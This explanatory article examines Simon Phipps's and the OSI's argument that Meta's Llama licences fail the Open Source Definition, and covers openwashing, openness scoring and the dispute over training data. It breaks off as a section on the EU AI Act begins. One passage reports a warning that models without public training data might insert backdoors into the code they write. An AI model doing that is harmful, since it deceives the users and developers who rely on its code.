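# Simon Phipps on whether open-weight models like Llama count as open source

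## Who Simon Phipps is and what "open source" means

Simon Phipps is a computer scientist who directs standards and European policy work at the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and a list of the software licences that meet it. He holds that Llama, the family of large language models that Meta offers for download, is not open source, because Meta's licence withholds freedoms that open source requires. The label now has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from some duties, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*.

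### From Sun to the OSI

Simon Phipps joined Sun Microsystems, a maker of servers and workstations, in 2000. He became its chief open source officer in 2005 and worked on moving its software onto open-source terms. Phipps writes in *About The Author* that, before he left in 2010, Sun put the full Java platform, the Solaris operating system, the SPARC processor architecture and the rest of a broad portfolio under OSI-approved licences. Competitors could then change the Java code and ship the result without asking Sun, as long as they kept to the licence.

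He became involved with the OSI in 2008 as a board observer. He was president from 2012 to 2015 and again from 2017, after Allison Randal stepped down to work on a PhD, according to Linux Today's *OSI's Simon Phipps on Open Source's Past and Future*. In early 2020 he moved to his present job, which the Open Source Initiative's *Our team* page lists as Standards & EU Policy Director.

Most of that job has little to do with AI. In the Open Source Initiative's *2025 annual report*, Phipps appears as the OSI's representative at ETSI, a European standards body, where members elected him vice-chair of a working group on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The report's separate account of the OSI's AI policy work does not mention him. The programme of FOSDEM (2025), a large developers' conference in Brussels, shows a similar split. Jordan Maris, the OSI's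 EU policy analyst, gave the talk on the AI Act and openwashing (presenting a product as open when its terms or contents are not), and Phipps joined a panel on how three EU laws, including the AI Act, were working in practice. His view of Llama is best read as a general conviction about licences applied to a new kind of product.

### Four freedoms and ten points

That conviction comes from the free software movement of the 1980s. The Free Software Foundation, started by the programmer Richard Stallman, defines "free" by four freedoms, numbered from zero, rather than by price. Freedom 0 is the freedom to run a program as you wish, for any purpose. Freedom 1 is the freedom to study how it works and change it, which in practice requires the source code. Freedom 2 is the freedom to pass on copies of the original, and Freedom 3 is the freedom to pass on copies of your own modified version. Belshaw,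 in *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*, takes these freedoms as the starting point for thinking about AI as well.

The term "open source" dates from 1998, when the OSI was founded. Its founders wanted to "dump the confrontational attitude" associated with free software and sell the same idea on business grounds, according to the OSI's own history, quoted in *Notions of Openness* (2006). They also wanted a test that a lawyer could apply, which the Open Source Definition provides in ten points. The first four require that the licence allow redistribution, that the source code be available, and that people be able to make and distribute modified versions, though authors can require that their original code be kept distinct. Points 7 to 10 close loopholes. For example, the rights must apply to everyone who receives the program, and must still apply if someone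 takes it out of the product it came in.

Points 5 and 6 matter most for Llama. *Notions of Openness* summarises them as ruling out "discrimination against persons or groups" and "discrimination against fields of endeavor". The definition's examples of forbidden restrictions are bans on use in a business and on use in genetic research. Well-meaning authors find both points awkward, because good intentions don't exempt a restriction. A licence that forbids military use fails point 6, and one that excludes a company with a bad record fails point 5.

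Phipps defends this strictness on practical grounds. In Intel's *Simon Phipps Talks the Past, Present, and Future of Open Source*, an interview from September 2022, he said the whole point of open source licences "was to give you permission in advance." His example is a programmer who finds a good scheduling algorithm in someone else's software and wants to use it in a game. An open source licence lets the programmer take it. If the licence limits the field of use, the programmer has to stop and find out whether a game is allowed, which at work means asking the legal or purchasing department. Phipps thinks projects succeed through a network effect, in which many strangers build on the code without having to think hard about it, and that every request for permission drives some of them away.

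He also answered the objection that some uses should be forbidden. He said that dictatorships typically act with materials they obtained legally, and that a project with an ethical licence may end up "ethically pure" and unknown. He would rather work through incentives and community norms, though he admitted that he could not yet say concretely how. This is the weak point in his argument, because someone who believes that a powerful AI model can do far more harm than a scheduling algorithm may accept the network effect and still want the restrictions. The interview does little to resolve this, since it is about ordinary software and came out some months before the first Llama model.

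Phipps also holds that "Open Source is a defined term", as he wrote at the head of a slide for the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, while he was president of the Open Source Initiative (OSI). He wrote that software developers around the world use the term for software that comes with source code under an OSI-approved licence. If he is right, a company cannot make its product open source by announcing that it is. But his definition is for software, and a language model is only partly software. The OSI conceded this in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, its first complaint about Meta's use of the label for Llama 2, where it prefaced the charge with the words "even assuming the term can be validly applied to a large language model".

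### What counts as the source of a model

A program's source is easy to identify. It is the text a programmer writes, which other programmers can read and a compiler translates into instructions for the machine. To change the program, you edit the text and compile it again.

A language model is made differently. Its developers write a training program, collect an enormous body of text, and let the program adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts that text well. These numbers, called weights, hold everything the model has learned, and the model cannot run without them. People didn't write the weights and can't read them as they would read code.

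A developer who releases a model can therefore share or withhold several things. The weights let other people run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. There is separate code for running the model and for training it. The training data would let outsiders look for bias, private information or copyrighted books. Documentation records how the developers built and tested the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever the licence allows and whatever else the developer withholds. Llama is an open-weight model, and so are many models with far more permissive licences than Meta's.

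For programs, the Open Source Definition's second point identifies the source as the "preferred form" for making changes, meaning the version that a programmer would choose to work on. When the Open Source Initiative (OSI) began consulting on AI in 2022, its main aim was to work out what that rule means for a model. In *What is Open Source AI*, Stefano Maffulli (2025), then the OSI's executive director, illustrated the difficulty to an audience with a newspaper story about a father who photographed his toddler for a doctor and had the picture flagged as abuse by Google's software. Maffulli called this a bug and asked how anyone would fix it. An engineer could search an ordinary program for the faulty line, but a trained classifier has no such line, and the cause may lie in the examples it learned from.

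So the preferred form depends on the change somebody wants to make. The weights and some fine-tuning code are enough to teach a model a law firm's vocabulary, and hardly anyone would choose to start again from the raw data for that. But you need to know what went into a model to find out why it treats one group of people worse than another, or to rebuild it without a suspect set of documents.

The OSI's answer is the Open Source AI Definition, which it released in October 2024. It restates the four freedoms as the freedoms to use, study, modify and share an AI system. The first of them already read, in the draft that Willison (2024), in *27th August 2024*, reproduced, as use "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", which is very close to what Phipps had told Intel two years before. The definition then names three things that a developer must provide so that people can exercise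 those freedoms:

- the weights and other parameters, under terms that the OSI approves;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved licence;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item covers where the data came from, how the developers selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get any of it that is publicly available or for sale. Developers do not have to publish all of the data, a compromise that some open-source advocates reject. A release that contains only the weights meets at most the first requirement, and only if its licence is free of restrictions.

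Not everyone thinks software is the right model for openness in AI. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, point out that ideas about it have borrowed heavily from open source software and taken on its favourable associations. Their taxonomy has three themes: freedom, interactivity and inclusiveness. Phipps's case against Llama is wholly about freedom. A reader who cares more about whether researchers can get a capable model at all could accept all his points about the licence and still think Meta had done something useful.

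### The 2023 keynote

Phipps applied his idea of software freedom to AI in *Regulation, AI and the State of Software Freedom in Europe*, a keynote at SFSCON 2023, a free software conference in Bolzano, Italy. According to its slides, open source lets users and developers "decide for themselves how and where to use a technology" and do so "without the need to engage with another party". The first part restates freedom 0, and the second is the permission in advance from the Intel interview. The second part is a demanding standard, because a licence that gives almost everyone permission still fails it if a few people have to ask the owner.

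One slide divides a machine-learning system into three parts. The first is software written by humans and covered by copyright, which must be open source. The second is the architecture, weights and training parameters, which must carry no restrictions on who can use them or how, or on retraining and redistribution. The requirements on "who" and "how" apply points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition to weights. The third part is the data. The slide states that raw data is not the preferred form for modifying a model, but leaves open whether the definition can therefore ignore the original data.

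The slides never mention Llama, although Meta had released Llama 2 that July and called it open source. Under the heading "Fauxpen source", Phipps listed two software licences. The Business Source License (the slide says "Software" instead of "Source") typically limits commercial use for some years before the code becomes open. The Server Side Public License puts heavy conditions on anyone who sells the software as an online service. AI appears further down the same slide, without a company's name. Meta's licence requires some companies to get Meta's permission and forbids some uses. Applying the keynote's test to it gives a clear result, though Phipps doesn't do so in the slides.

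Some of the keynote's material was shared within the OSI. *Moving a step closer to defining Open Source AI* (Maffulli, 2024) includes the same slide on the history of open source and a version of the same "Golden Rule", that people who like a system should be able to share it. The three-part slide on machine learning may also come from shared OSI material. The phrase about not having to engage another party is more reliable evidence of what Phipps himself thinks, because he had made the same point in his own words a year earlier.

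### How much Phipps has said

Phipps's only known comments on Llama itself are a few short social media posts from 2025. He sets his account to delete old posts automatically, so readers depend partly on copies kept by other servers. In December 2024 he gave a talk in Paris titled "What is Open Source AI? The Journey to a Definition", which is listed among the events on the Open Source Initiative's *THE open source ai definition 1.0* page. The articles he signed on the Open Source Initiative's blog between April 2022 and April 2023 are about the Cyber Resilience Act, patents in technical standards, app stores and the social network Mastodon, not AI models.

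The OSI has published much fuller criticism of Meta, and it would be surprising if one of its directors disagreed with the main points. But Phipps's role there is not enough evidence to attribute any particular step in the organisation's reasoning to him.

In a short post written before the OSI had finished its AI definition, Phipps praised the American cybersecurity agency CISA for using "open foundation models" to mean models with widely available weights, and for not using the term "open source AI" until somebody had defined it. In another short post, he credited Facebook (now Meta) with creating and maintaining significant open source software, citing React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Facebook released React under the MIT licence, which is OSI-approved and doesn't restrict who may use the code or for what purpose.

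## Meta's Llama licence tested against the Open Source Definition

Meta has changed Llama's terms with almost every generation. It released the first LLaMA in February 2023 for research only, according to the *Llama 2 Community License Guide* from the Korean company SK Telecom. That restriction fails point 6 of the Open Source Definition because it rules out business use. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under its own "community licence", which allowed commercial use. The licence let people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. Later versions have kept that grant, and the dispute is about the conditions attached to it.

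| Condition | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with over 700 million users need Meta's permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No use of the model or its output to improve other language models | Yes | No | No |
| List of banned uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Built with Llama" label, and "Llama" in the names of some other models | No | Yes | Yes |
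| No rights to multimodal models for people and firms based in the EU | No | No | Yes |

### The 700-million-user threshold

Section 2 of Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) applies to any company that, together with its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in March 2025, the calendar month before Llama 4's release on April 5. Such a company has no rights under the licence unless Meta grants them "in its sole discretion".

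Suppose a firm's messaging app had 750 million users in March 2025, 50 million over the limit. The firm can't use Llama 4 without Meta's permission, even in an internal tool for 200 employees, because the count covers all its products, not only those that contain Llama. It would still need permission if the app shrank to 400 million users by 2027, since the clause refers only to March 2025. The one exception is that Section 2 does not apply to a company that receives Llama inside someone else's finished product, so the firm could buy a search tool with Llama built in.

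Suppose a start-up had 2 million users in March 2025, built its product on Llama 4, and passed 700 million users in April 2027. The clause would not apply to it, because only the March 2025 figure matters, and the start-up would keep its rights to Llama 4 however large it grew. But if Meta released another Llama in May 2027 with the same wording in its licence, the start-up would need permission to use that model.

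Summaries of the licence often omit the release-date test. SK Telecom, for example, advises that any service with 700 million users or more needs a separate licence from Meta, without mentioning the date, although the Llama 2 clause has the same test. The clause affects only companies that were already that large on the day of release, not start-ups that reach that size later. Fortune (2023) described the Llama 2 version as a move to lock out rivals. The clause still fails point 5, because it denies some companies rights that everyone else receives automatically.

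### Training other models, and what to call them

Llama 2 came with a second restriction aimed at competitors. Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* forbade people to use the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 and models derived from it. Developers often use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one. A university lab that did this with Llama 2 and another company's small model would have broken the licence, even if it never distributed Llama. The ban conflicts with freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and with point 6, because it closes off a field of work.

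With Llama 3.1, released on July 23, 2024, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's output to train other models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a comparison published the next day, shows that the licence for Llama 3, released in April, still contained the ban. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that from Llama 3.1 onwards developers may train other models on Llama's output if they credit Llama. The change is not retroactive, so the ban still applies to anyone using Llama 2 or Llama 3.

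The Llama 4 licence requires anyone who distributes a product containing Llama to display "Built with Llama" prominently. Anyone who trains another model on Llama's output and distributes it must also put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. In Meta's example, a developer who trains a separate model on a dataset generated with Llama 3.1 has to call it "Llama Xxxx". This applies even if the new model contains none of Meta's weights. The licence permits this use of the trademark under Meta's brand guidelines, and any goodwill from that use belongs to Meta.

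The case against the naming requirement is weaker than the case against the other terms. Open-source licences commonly require credit, and the Open Source Definition lets an author insist that modified versions carry a different name. Meta instead requires the Llama name, even on models that are arguably not versions of Llama. Covering those models comes close to breaking point 9, which forbids restrictions on other software distributed alongside the licensed program. But point 9 was written for separate programs on the same disk, and applying it to a model trained on another model's output stretches its meaning somewhat.

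### Banned uses and excluded Europeans

The acceptable use policy is part of the licence, so if a user breaks the policy, Meta may terminate the agreement and require them to delete the model. Much of the Llama 2 policy covers things that are already crimes, such as terrorism, fraud and human trafficking. It also rules out lawful work, such as military and nuclear applications, "regulated/controlled substances", and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technologies or heavy machinery. Meta explains in its FAQ that the company running the City of Burlington's electricity grid could not use Llama to help manage the grid, but could use it for unrelated tasks. These limits conflict with freedom 0 and point 6, however sensible each one is.

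Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others whose planned use the licence forbids or does not clearly allow to send an email, and says it will consider requests case by case. Phipps sees the need to ask as a defect in itself, even though some requests will presumably be approved.

Llama 3.2 introduced a geographic restriction, and Llama 4 kept it. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to use, copy and modify any multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text, for example) from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. According to the FAQ, an engineer in Lyon who works for an American company may use the model at work but not for a personal project. The American company may sell products containing the model in France, and residents may use them, but a Lyon start-up may not build the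 same products. This is discrimination against a group of people in the plain sense of point 5, and it removes all four freedoms for those it covers.

### What the OSI said, and where Phipps agrees

In 2023, the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source. It said the licence's user threshold and acceptable use policy failed points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition, and that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It asked Meta to correct the description, but did not question Meta's wish to hold back competitors.

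The OSI's argument against limits on use is that nobody can predict what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, came to be used in medical devices and rockets because no licence term prevented it. The OSI thought that work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure might also be highly beneficial. It even objected to the requirement to obey the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. This objection is less persuasive in practice, because people have to obey the law whatever a licence requires, but it has force because the clause adds a private penalty, the loss of the model, to whatever the state imposes.

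In 2025 the Open Source Initiative published a second statement, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It endorsed the Free Software Foundation's finding that the Llama 3.1 licence fails freedom 0, and argued that this conclusion does not depend on the new Open Source AI Definition. The statement overstates the newer licences' restrictions when it says they exclude "any persons in the European Union from using the model". The exclusion covers only multimodal models and does not apply to employees of foreign firms or to end users.

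Phipps's statements match the OSI's on two points. The first is that a firm with 750 million users lacks the permission in advance that he described to Intel. The OSI's 2023 statement makes this point in almost the same words as his keynote that year, so the phrasing may be the organisation's. The second is that people should be free to use a model's weights without limits, which he also said in the keynote. He is not known to have commented on the licence's naming rule, its exclusion of Europeans or its requirement to obey the law.

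### Meta's case for its licence

Meta launched Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source LLM", a description that Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes*, dismissed as "open source washing". Meta has since described Llama more carefully. Its FAQ includes the question of whether Llama models are open source. Instead of saying yes, Meta answers that they come under "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse. There is still a serious case for the licence, and for calling it "open".

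The Open Source Definition was written for programs. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, argued in 2023 that existing licences were not designed for software that takes in vast amounts of outside data. A model trained on other people's writing may produce something that infringes copyright, and ordinary licences give users very little protection if it does. Pineau's premise is hard to dispute, since the OSI had itself doubted whether the term "open source" could apply to a language model.

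But the Llama licence gives users no protection against copyright claims, and it makes them cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their own rights loses the licence. The disputed terms also have little to do with how a model differs from a program. For example, a limit of 700 million users would fail point 5 of the Open Source Definition even if it appeared in the licence for a spreadsheet program.

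Most companies have far fewer than 700 million users, as SK Telecom notes, and the date test makes the clause milder than many people think. For a small Canadian firm that wants a customer-service chatbot, Llama is close to open source in everyday use. This is a good argument for using Llama, but it doesn't extend to the licence's other terms. The acceptable use policy binds every user, and the rule on multimodal models excludes start-ups and hobbyists in the European Union. Even the Canadian firm has to read the policy, and check it again if a hospital or a power company wants to buy the chatbot. Phipps described this burden to Intel, and it falls even on people whose use is allowed.

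Misuse gives Meta a better reason for restrictions. The company explains in its FAQ that it can't see what people type into a downloaded model or what comes out. It also can't recall the copies, so a contract is one of its few remaining means of control. A contract may not deter a criminal, but it could restrain a legitimate business with lawyers and a reputation to protect. Someone who thinks models are becoming dangerous could reasonably want such restrictions and consider the OSI's examples of rockets and medical devices irrelevant.

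Even so, the argument supports only some of the terms. The user threshold and the naming duty do not prevent harm, and European hobbyists are no more dangerous than American ones. A developer can also test a model before release and train it to refuse dangerous requests, both of which are compatible with an open-source licence. Meta has moved in this direction. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in August 2026 that independent directors would gain the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). If Meta still believes a particular model needs limits on use, it can impose them and call the model open-weight.

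Zuckerberg's larger argument is about access. At the launch of Llama 2 he said open source drives innovation because it lets many more developers build with new technology. By 2026 he was also making a political case. *Meta to release new AI model’s weights* (Sunil, 2026) reports an essay from that August in which he rejected the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" and wanted superintelligence spread widely. Some open-source advocates accept much of this. Amanda Brock, who heads the British group OpenUK, noted that the Llama 2 licence lacked OSI approval but praised the release as a step towards moving AI "from the hands of the few to the many" (Slashdot, *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*). The OSI also welcomed the lower barriers to access.

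The benefits are real, and a restricted Llama is more useful to most developers than no Llama. But the benefits come from the downloadable weights, and they would be the same if Meta stopped calling Llama open source. The licence also fits awkwardly with the argument about power. Its user threshold lets Meta, one of the largest companies, decide which of the others may use Llama, which weakens any defence that the threshold spreads power by holding back the largest companies.

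### Meta's releases in late 2026

In April 2026 Meta stopped offering its leading model for download. It launched Muse Spark, the first model in a new series, as a closed product, and only selected partners got a "private preview" that let them use it in their own software. Fortune (2026) judged this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions.

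Meta partly reversed course in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes it as Meta's first open release in more than a year. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta chose the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence is OSI-approved and has no user threshold, banned uses or excluded countries. Meta has therefore shown that it can release a language model under a standard open-source licence, which weakens the claim that AI needs a special one. People worried about misuse can reply that Glimmer is small and that stronger models call for more caution. The licence also covers only part of the Open Source AI Definition, which requires training code and information about the data as well.

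Meta released the larger model, an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark, on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced downloadable weights under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that companies selling the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement once their gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. The licence also requires products to show a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses.

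The new threshold is narrower than Llama's because it affects only companies that sell access to the model. But it is far lower and, as Riley describes it, also applies to companies that later grow past it. A hosting start-up with revenue of $5 million in its first year and $25 million in its second would need Meta's agreement in the second year, whereas the start-up in the Llama example never would. The limits on who may sell the model and what people may do with it would fail points 5 and 6, as Llama's do. This time, though, Meta's announcement calls the model "open-weight" and never "open source".

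Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as reasons the company generally does not open-source its most advanced technology.

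## Openwashing and Phipps's objection to degrees of openness

In a 2025 social media post, Phipps criticised people who say "AI openness" instead of "open source AI", arguing that the vaguer phrase lets them avoid committing to actual freedoms. He described "open" as an event that leads to freedom, not as a scale, and warned against the excuse "it's open enough".

The phrase has since entered official use, with help from Phipps's own organisation, the OSI. *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (O'Brien, 2026), a newsletter from the OSI's executive director, mentions the OSI's work with the G7 on its "Vision on AI Openness".

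### Why permissions don't average out

Phipps's earlier remarks about permission help explain his objection. Someone who has downloaded a model wants to know whether they may use it for their purpose. An open source licence permits any use. If an index rates the model 80% open, they still have to find out what the missing 20% is and whether it affects them. That means asking the legal department, which is what Phipps complained about to Intel.

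An overall score can also hide the item that matters most to a particular user. Suppose an index gives one point for each of ten items, including the licence. Model A comes with all its data, code and documentation, but its licence forbids commercial use, so it scores nine. Model B has a permissive licence and good documentation, but its developer reveals nothing about the training data, and it scores six. A small business can build a product on B but not on A, despite A's higher score. A university researcher looking for the cause of a bias would choose A.

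The OSI made a similar case in 2025 in *There are no "Degrees of Open"*, which rejects "80% open" and "open enough". The OSI acknowledges that open source projects differ in almost every other way. SQLite, a widely used database, has few contributors and no public roadmap, while a large foundation governs Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, but both give users the same freedoms. OpenForum Europe, a think tank on open technology, also holds that degrees of openness would undermine the real test, which is whether people have those freedoms.

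Phipps has supported scores in the past. In *Building A Scorecard*, written when he was an OSI board observer, he suggested that suppliers rate their own products on a "10-point Open Source Audit" and advertise the number of stars. The sample questions covered the licence, control of the copyright and trademarks, and how the community governed itself. In *Open By Rule*, Phipps (2016) recalled that in 2009 he had wanted every open source project to publish such a metric. He later applied his ten-rule benchmark to the draft bylaws of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, on a scale from -10 to 10, according to *OpenJDK governance Score Card*.

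Most of this is compatible with his later view, because he was grading how projects are run, which does come in degrees. He also reserved the term "open source business" for companies whose products all scored ten out of ten. But an OSI-approved licence was only one of the ten questions, so a supplier without one could still have advertised a few stars, which is very close to saying "it's open enough".

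### What counts as openwashing

The term "openwashing" predates the argument about AI. In *What is openwashing*, Masson (2015), writing from the OSI, applied it to people who claim to be open for the kudos but don't keep the promise, whether in software, education or government data. A contributor to *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, traced the practice to Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of the early 2000s and attributed it to the great market value of the open source label.

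*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) lists several forms of openwashing in AI, namely withholding parts of the technology, withholding documentation, and limiting access through sign-up forms or restrictive licences. Phipps's objection to Llama covers only the last of these. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, are more concerned with what developers withhold. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), they surveyed more than 45 text and image systems and found that many of those described as open source were "'open weight' at best". Many providers also withheld information about training data, and the researchers concluded that these providers were trying to evade scientific and legal scrutiny.

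Some people think critics use the word "openwashing" too freely. The software researcher Riehle (2024), in *What is "openwashing" (in software)?*, describes it as a way for supporters of community projects to shame commercial companies, even those that do supply open-source software. This complaint is weak in Llama's case, because the licence itself falls short of open source. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, found that forum members judge a release by what they can do with it and pay most attention to the weights. It concludes that partly open releases still support much useful work, and that critics should be more precise about what they call openwashing.

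### Grading a model part by part

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse respond to openwashing by grading each part of a release. They think openness in AI has several elements and comes in degrees, and they warn against judging a model by any single feature. Their index began with *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of alternatives to OpenAI's chatbot. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes how the index marked each model as closed, partly open or fully open on 13 criteria. Separate criteria covered the source code, the original training data and the original weights. Others covered the data and weights from a later stage, in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and whether the licence was OSI-approved. The 2024 version of the index has 14 criteria.

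The index's separate marks matter more than any total. A company might publish the small dataset it used to fine-tune a model but disclose nothing about the trillions of words it first trained the model on. A licence test wouldn't detect this, because the licence could be the same either way, but the index gives the two datasets different marks.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) avoids the problem of averages in another way. It sorts models into three classes according to how many parts the developer has released and whether each comes under an open licence. A model must have every part its class requires, so extra documentation can't make up for a restrictive licence. Phipps's argument has much less force against this scale because it is made of yes-or-no tests. The forum contributor who mentioned Microsoft offered researchers who grade models a similar compromise, which was to keep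 the columns for each component and add one showing whether the system passes the Open Source AI Definition.

One weakness of openness grades is that they usually measure what developers publish, not whether it is true. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of developers' training disclosures, acknowledges that it did not inspect the data or test whether anyone could reproduce the models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) attempts to make such checks possible for one model. Its developers set out to release the data, the training recipe and a tool that lets an outsider rerun a single training step and check that the result matches exactly.

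### Llama, DeepSeek and OLMo

Three releases show how much the two kinds of test can differ. DeepSeek R1 is a Chinese model released in January 2025. OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit.

| | Llama 4 | DeepSeek R1 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own, with limits on users and uses | MIT, OSI-approved | Apache 2.0, OSI-approved |
| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable | Downloadable |
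| Code | For running the model, but not the full training code | Some code and infrastructure, but not the full training code | Training, evaluation and data-preparation code |
| Training data | Not released | Not released | Released |

R1 resembles OLMo in its licence, which lets a company of any size, in any country, run the model, adapt it and sell the result without asking DeepSeek. But its training data is unavailable, as Llama's is. Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, passes on a warning from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert about Qwen 3, a Chinese model that also lacks public training data. Without that data, nobody can rule out that the model would add backdoors to the code it writes. Lambert says many companies won't use Qwen or DeepSeek models for reasons of this kind.

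Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, points out that a scientist without the training data can't check whether it contained the answers to a test. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, add that outsiders could not have used Llama 2's weights to build a rival to Llama 3. Programmers can take an open source program in a new direction without its original authors, but people who have only a model's weights depend on its developer for any fundamental change.

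None of this concerns restrictive licences, so Phipps's case against Llama doesn't settle whether R1 is open source. R1's weights seem to pass the test in his 2023 keynote, which left the question of the original data open. He is not known to have said since whether permissively licensed weights are enough on their own, or to have commented on DeepSeek or Qwen.

Releases like R1 are common, but it is hard to say how common. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026), a guest article on the website Euro Prospects, reported that 97% of Chinese open-source models use permissive licences while only 12% disclose their basic training data. These percentages are best treated as unverified, because the article gives no source, number of models or definition of "basic", and no earlier publication of them is known. The article also dates Llama 4's European restrictions to 2024, the year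 before Meta released the model.

Better-documented evidence supports the same conclusion. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on China's open-weight models by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, found that developers seldom share data or training code. Among popular models generally, not just Chinese ones, the share with disclosed training data fell from nearly 80% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to The Decoder's report on *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). For a model adapted from an earlier one, that study counted only the data used in the adaptation. These figures probably overstate disclosure, since a version of Llama fine-tuned on a public dataset could count as disclosed.

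Even a model's licensing is often unclear. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found that almost 70% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no licence. Without one, users can't tell what they are allowed to do. A permissive label may not settle this either. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 95.8% of the models in its audit lacked the licence text they were required to include. Labels can also mislead within one family of models. In the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), the Duke University researcher Gabriel Toscano described a Qwen licence with a limit of 100 million users, much like Meta's.

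### The dispute over training data

The OSI agrees that weights alone are not enough, but some open-source programmers think its definition concedes too much by accepting a description of the training data instead of the data itself. Barker (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose*, argued that the definition can't achieve its own goals without the complete data and might lower respect for the older definition for software. A critic in *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, another OSI forum discussion, disputed the claim that a description gives outsiders the same information as the original developers. The critic pointed out that the developers had the data itself, and that for many changes the data is the only thing you can work on.

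The OSI's reply is mainly legal. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of patients who agree to let developers train a medical model on their records but not to let anyone publish them. European copyright law lets developers train on protected works but not pass on copies. Rights also vary by country, so a dataset may be lawful to share in one place and unlawful in another. In a discussion of the OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, the OSI's Jordan Maris warned that if the definition required all the data, one copyrighted image included by accident could make every model trained on the dataset proprietary.

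These are good reasons why some developers can't publish their data, but they don't show that the resulting models should count as open source. A critic can answer that a program with a secret component doesn't qualify either, however good the reason for the secrecy. The OSI also makes a practical argument. In a statement quoted by Slashdot, it said a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche of models trainable on open data. This fits poorly with its refusal to accept "open enough". A further, more principled argument appears in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted from the OSI's draft, which said that data helps people study a model but is "not part of the preferred form" for changing an existing one. If that is right, users keep the freedom to modify a model without seeing its data.

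Dingemanse replied to Maris that the categories for data that is private or available for a fee leave "a lot of wiggle room" for companies acting in bad faith. He also noticed that Maris had described the rule as stricter than it is written. Someone still has to decide how much detail is enough, so the OSI's yes-or-no answer depends on a judgement of degree.

Maris said that, as far as he knew, every system that met the definition had released its dataset anyway, because describing data properly is so much work that publishing it is usually easier. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss model, shows that full disclosure is possible. It identifies every dataset used and the exact version, though outsiders have to get third-party data from its original providers. But the model's developers chose public datasets from the start, which a hospital training a model on patient records could not do.

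Others think the dispute gives the data too much importance. In *DeVault*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, SLi (2023) argued that training is so expensive and complicated that even someone with all the data and code might fail to reproduce a model. SLi considered the weights the more practical "source" for people who want to adapt one. On this view, a developer who published the data and code but kept the weights would not have released an open source model. The argument fairly describes what most users need, but it leaves out the few who audit or rebuild models, and other users may depend on them to find faults that came from the data.

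## Whether Llama qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act has separate open-source exemptions for AI systems and AI models. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applications, and a model is the component that gives the product its abilities.

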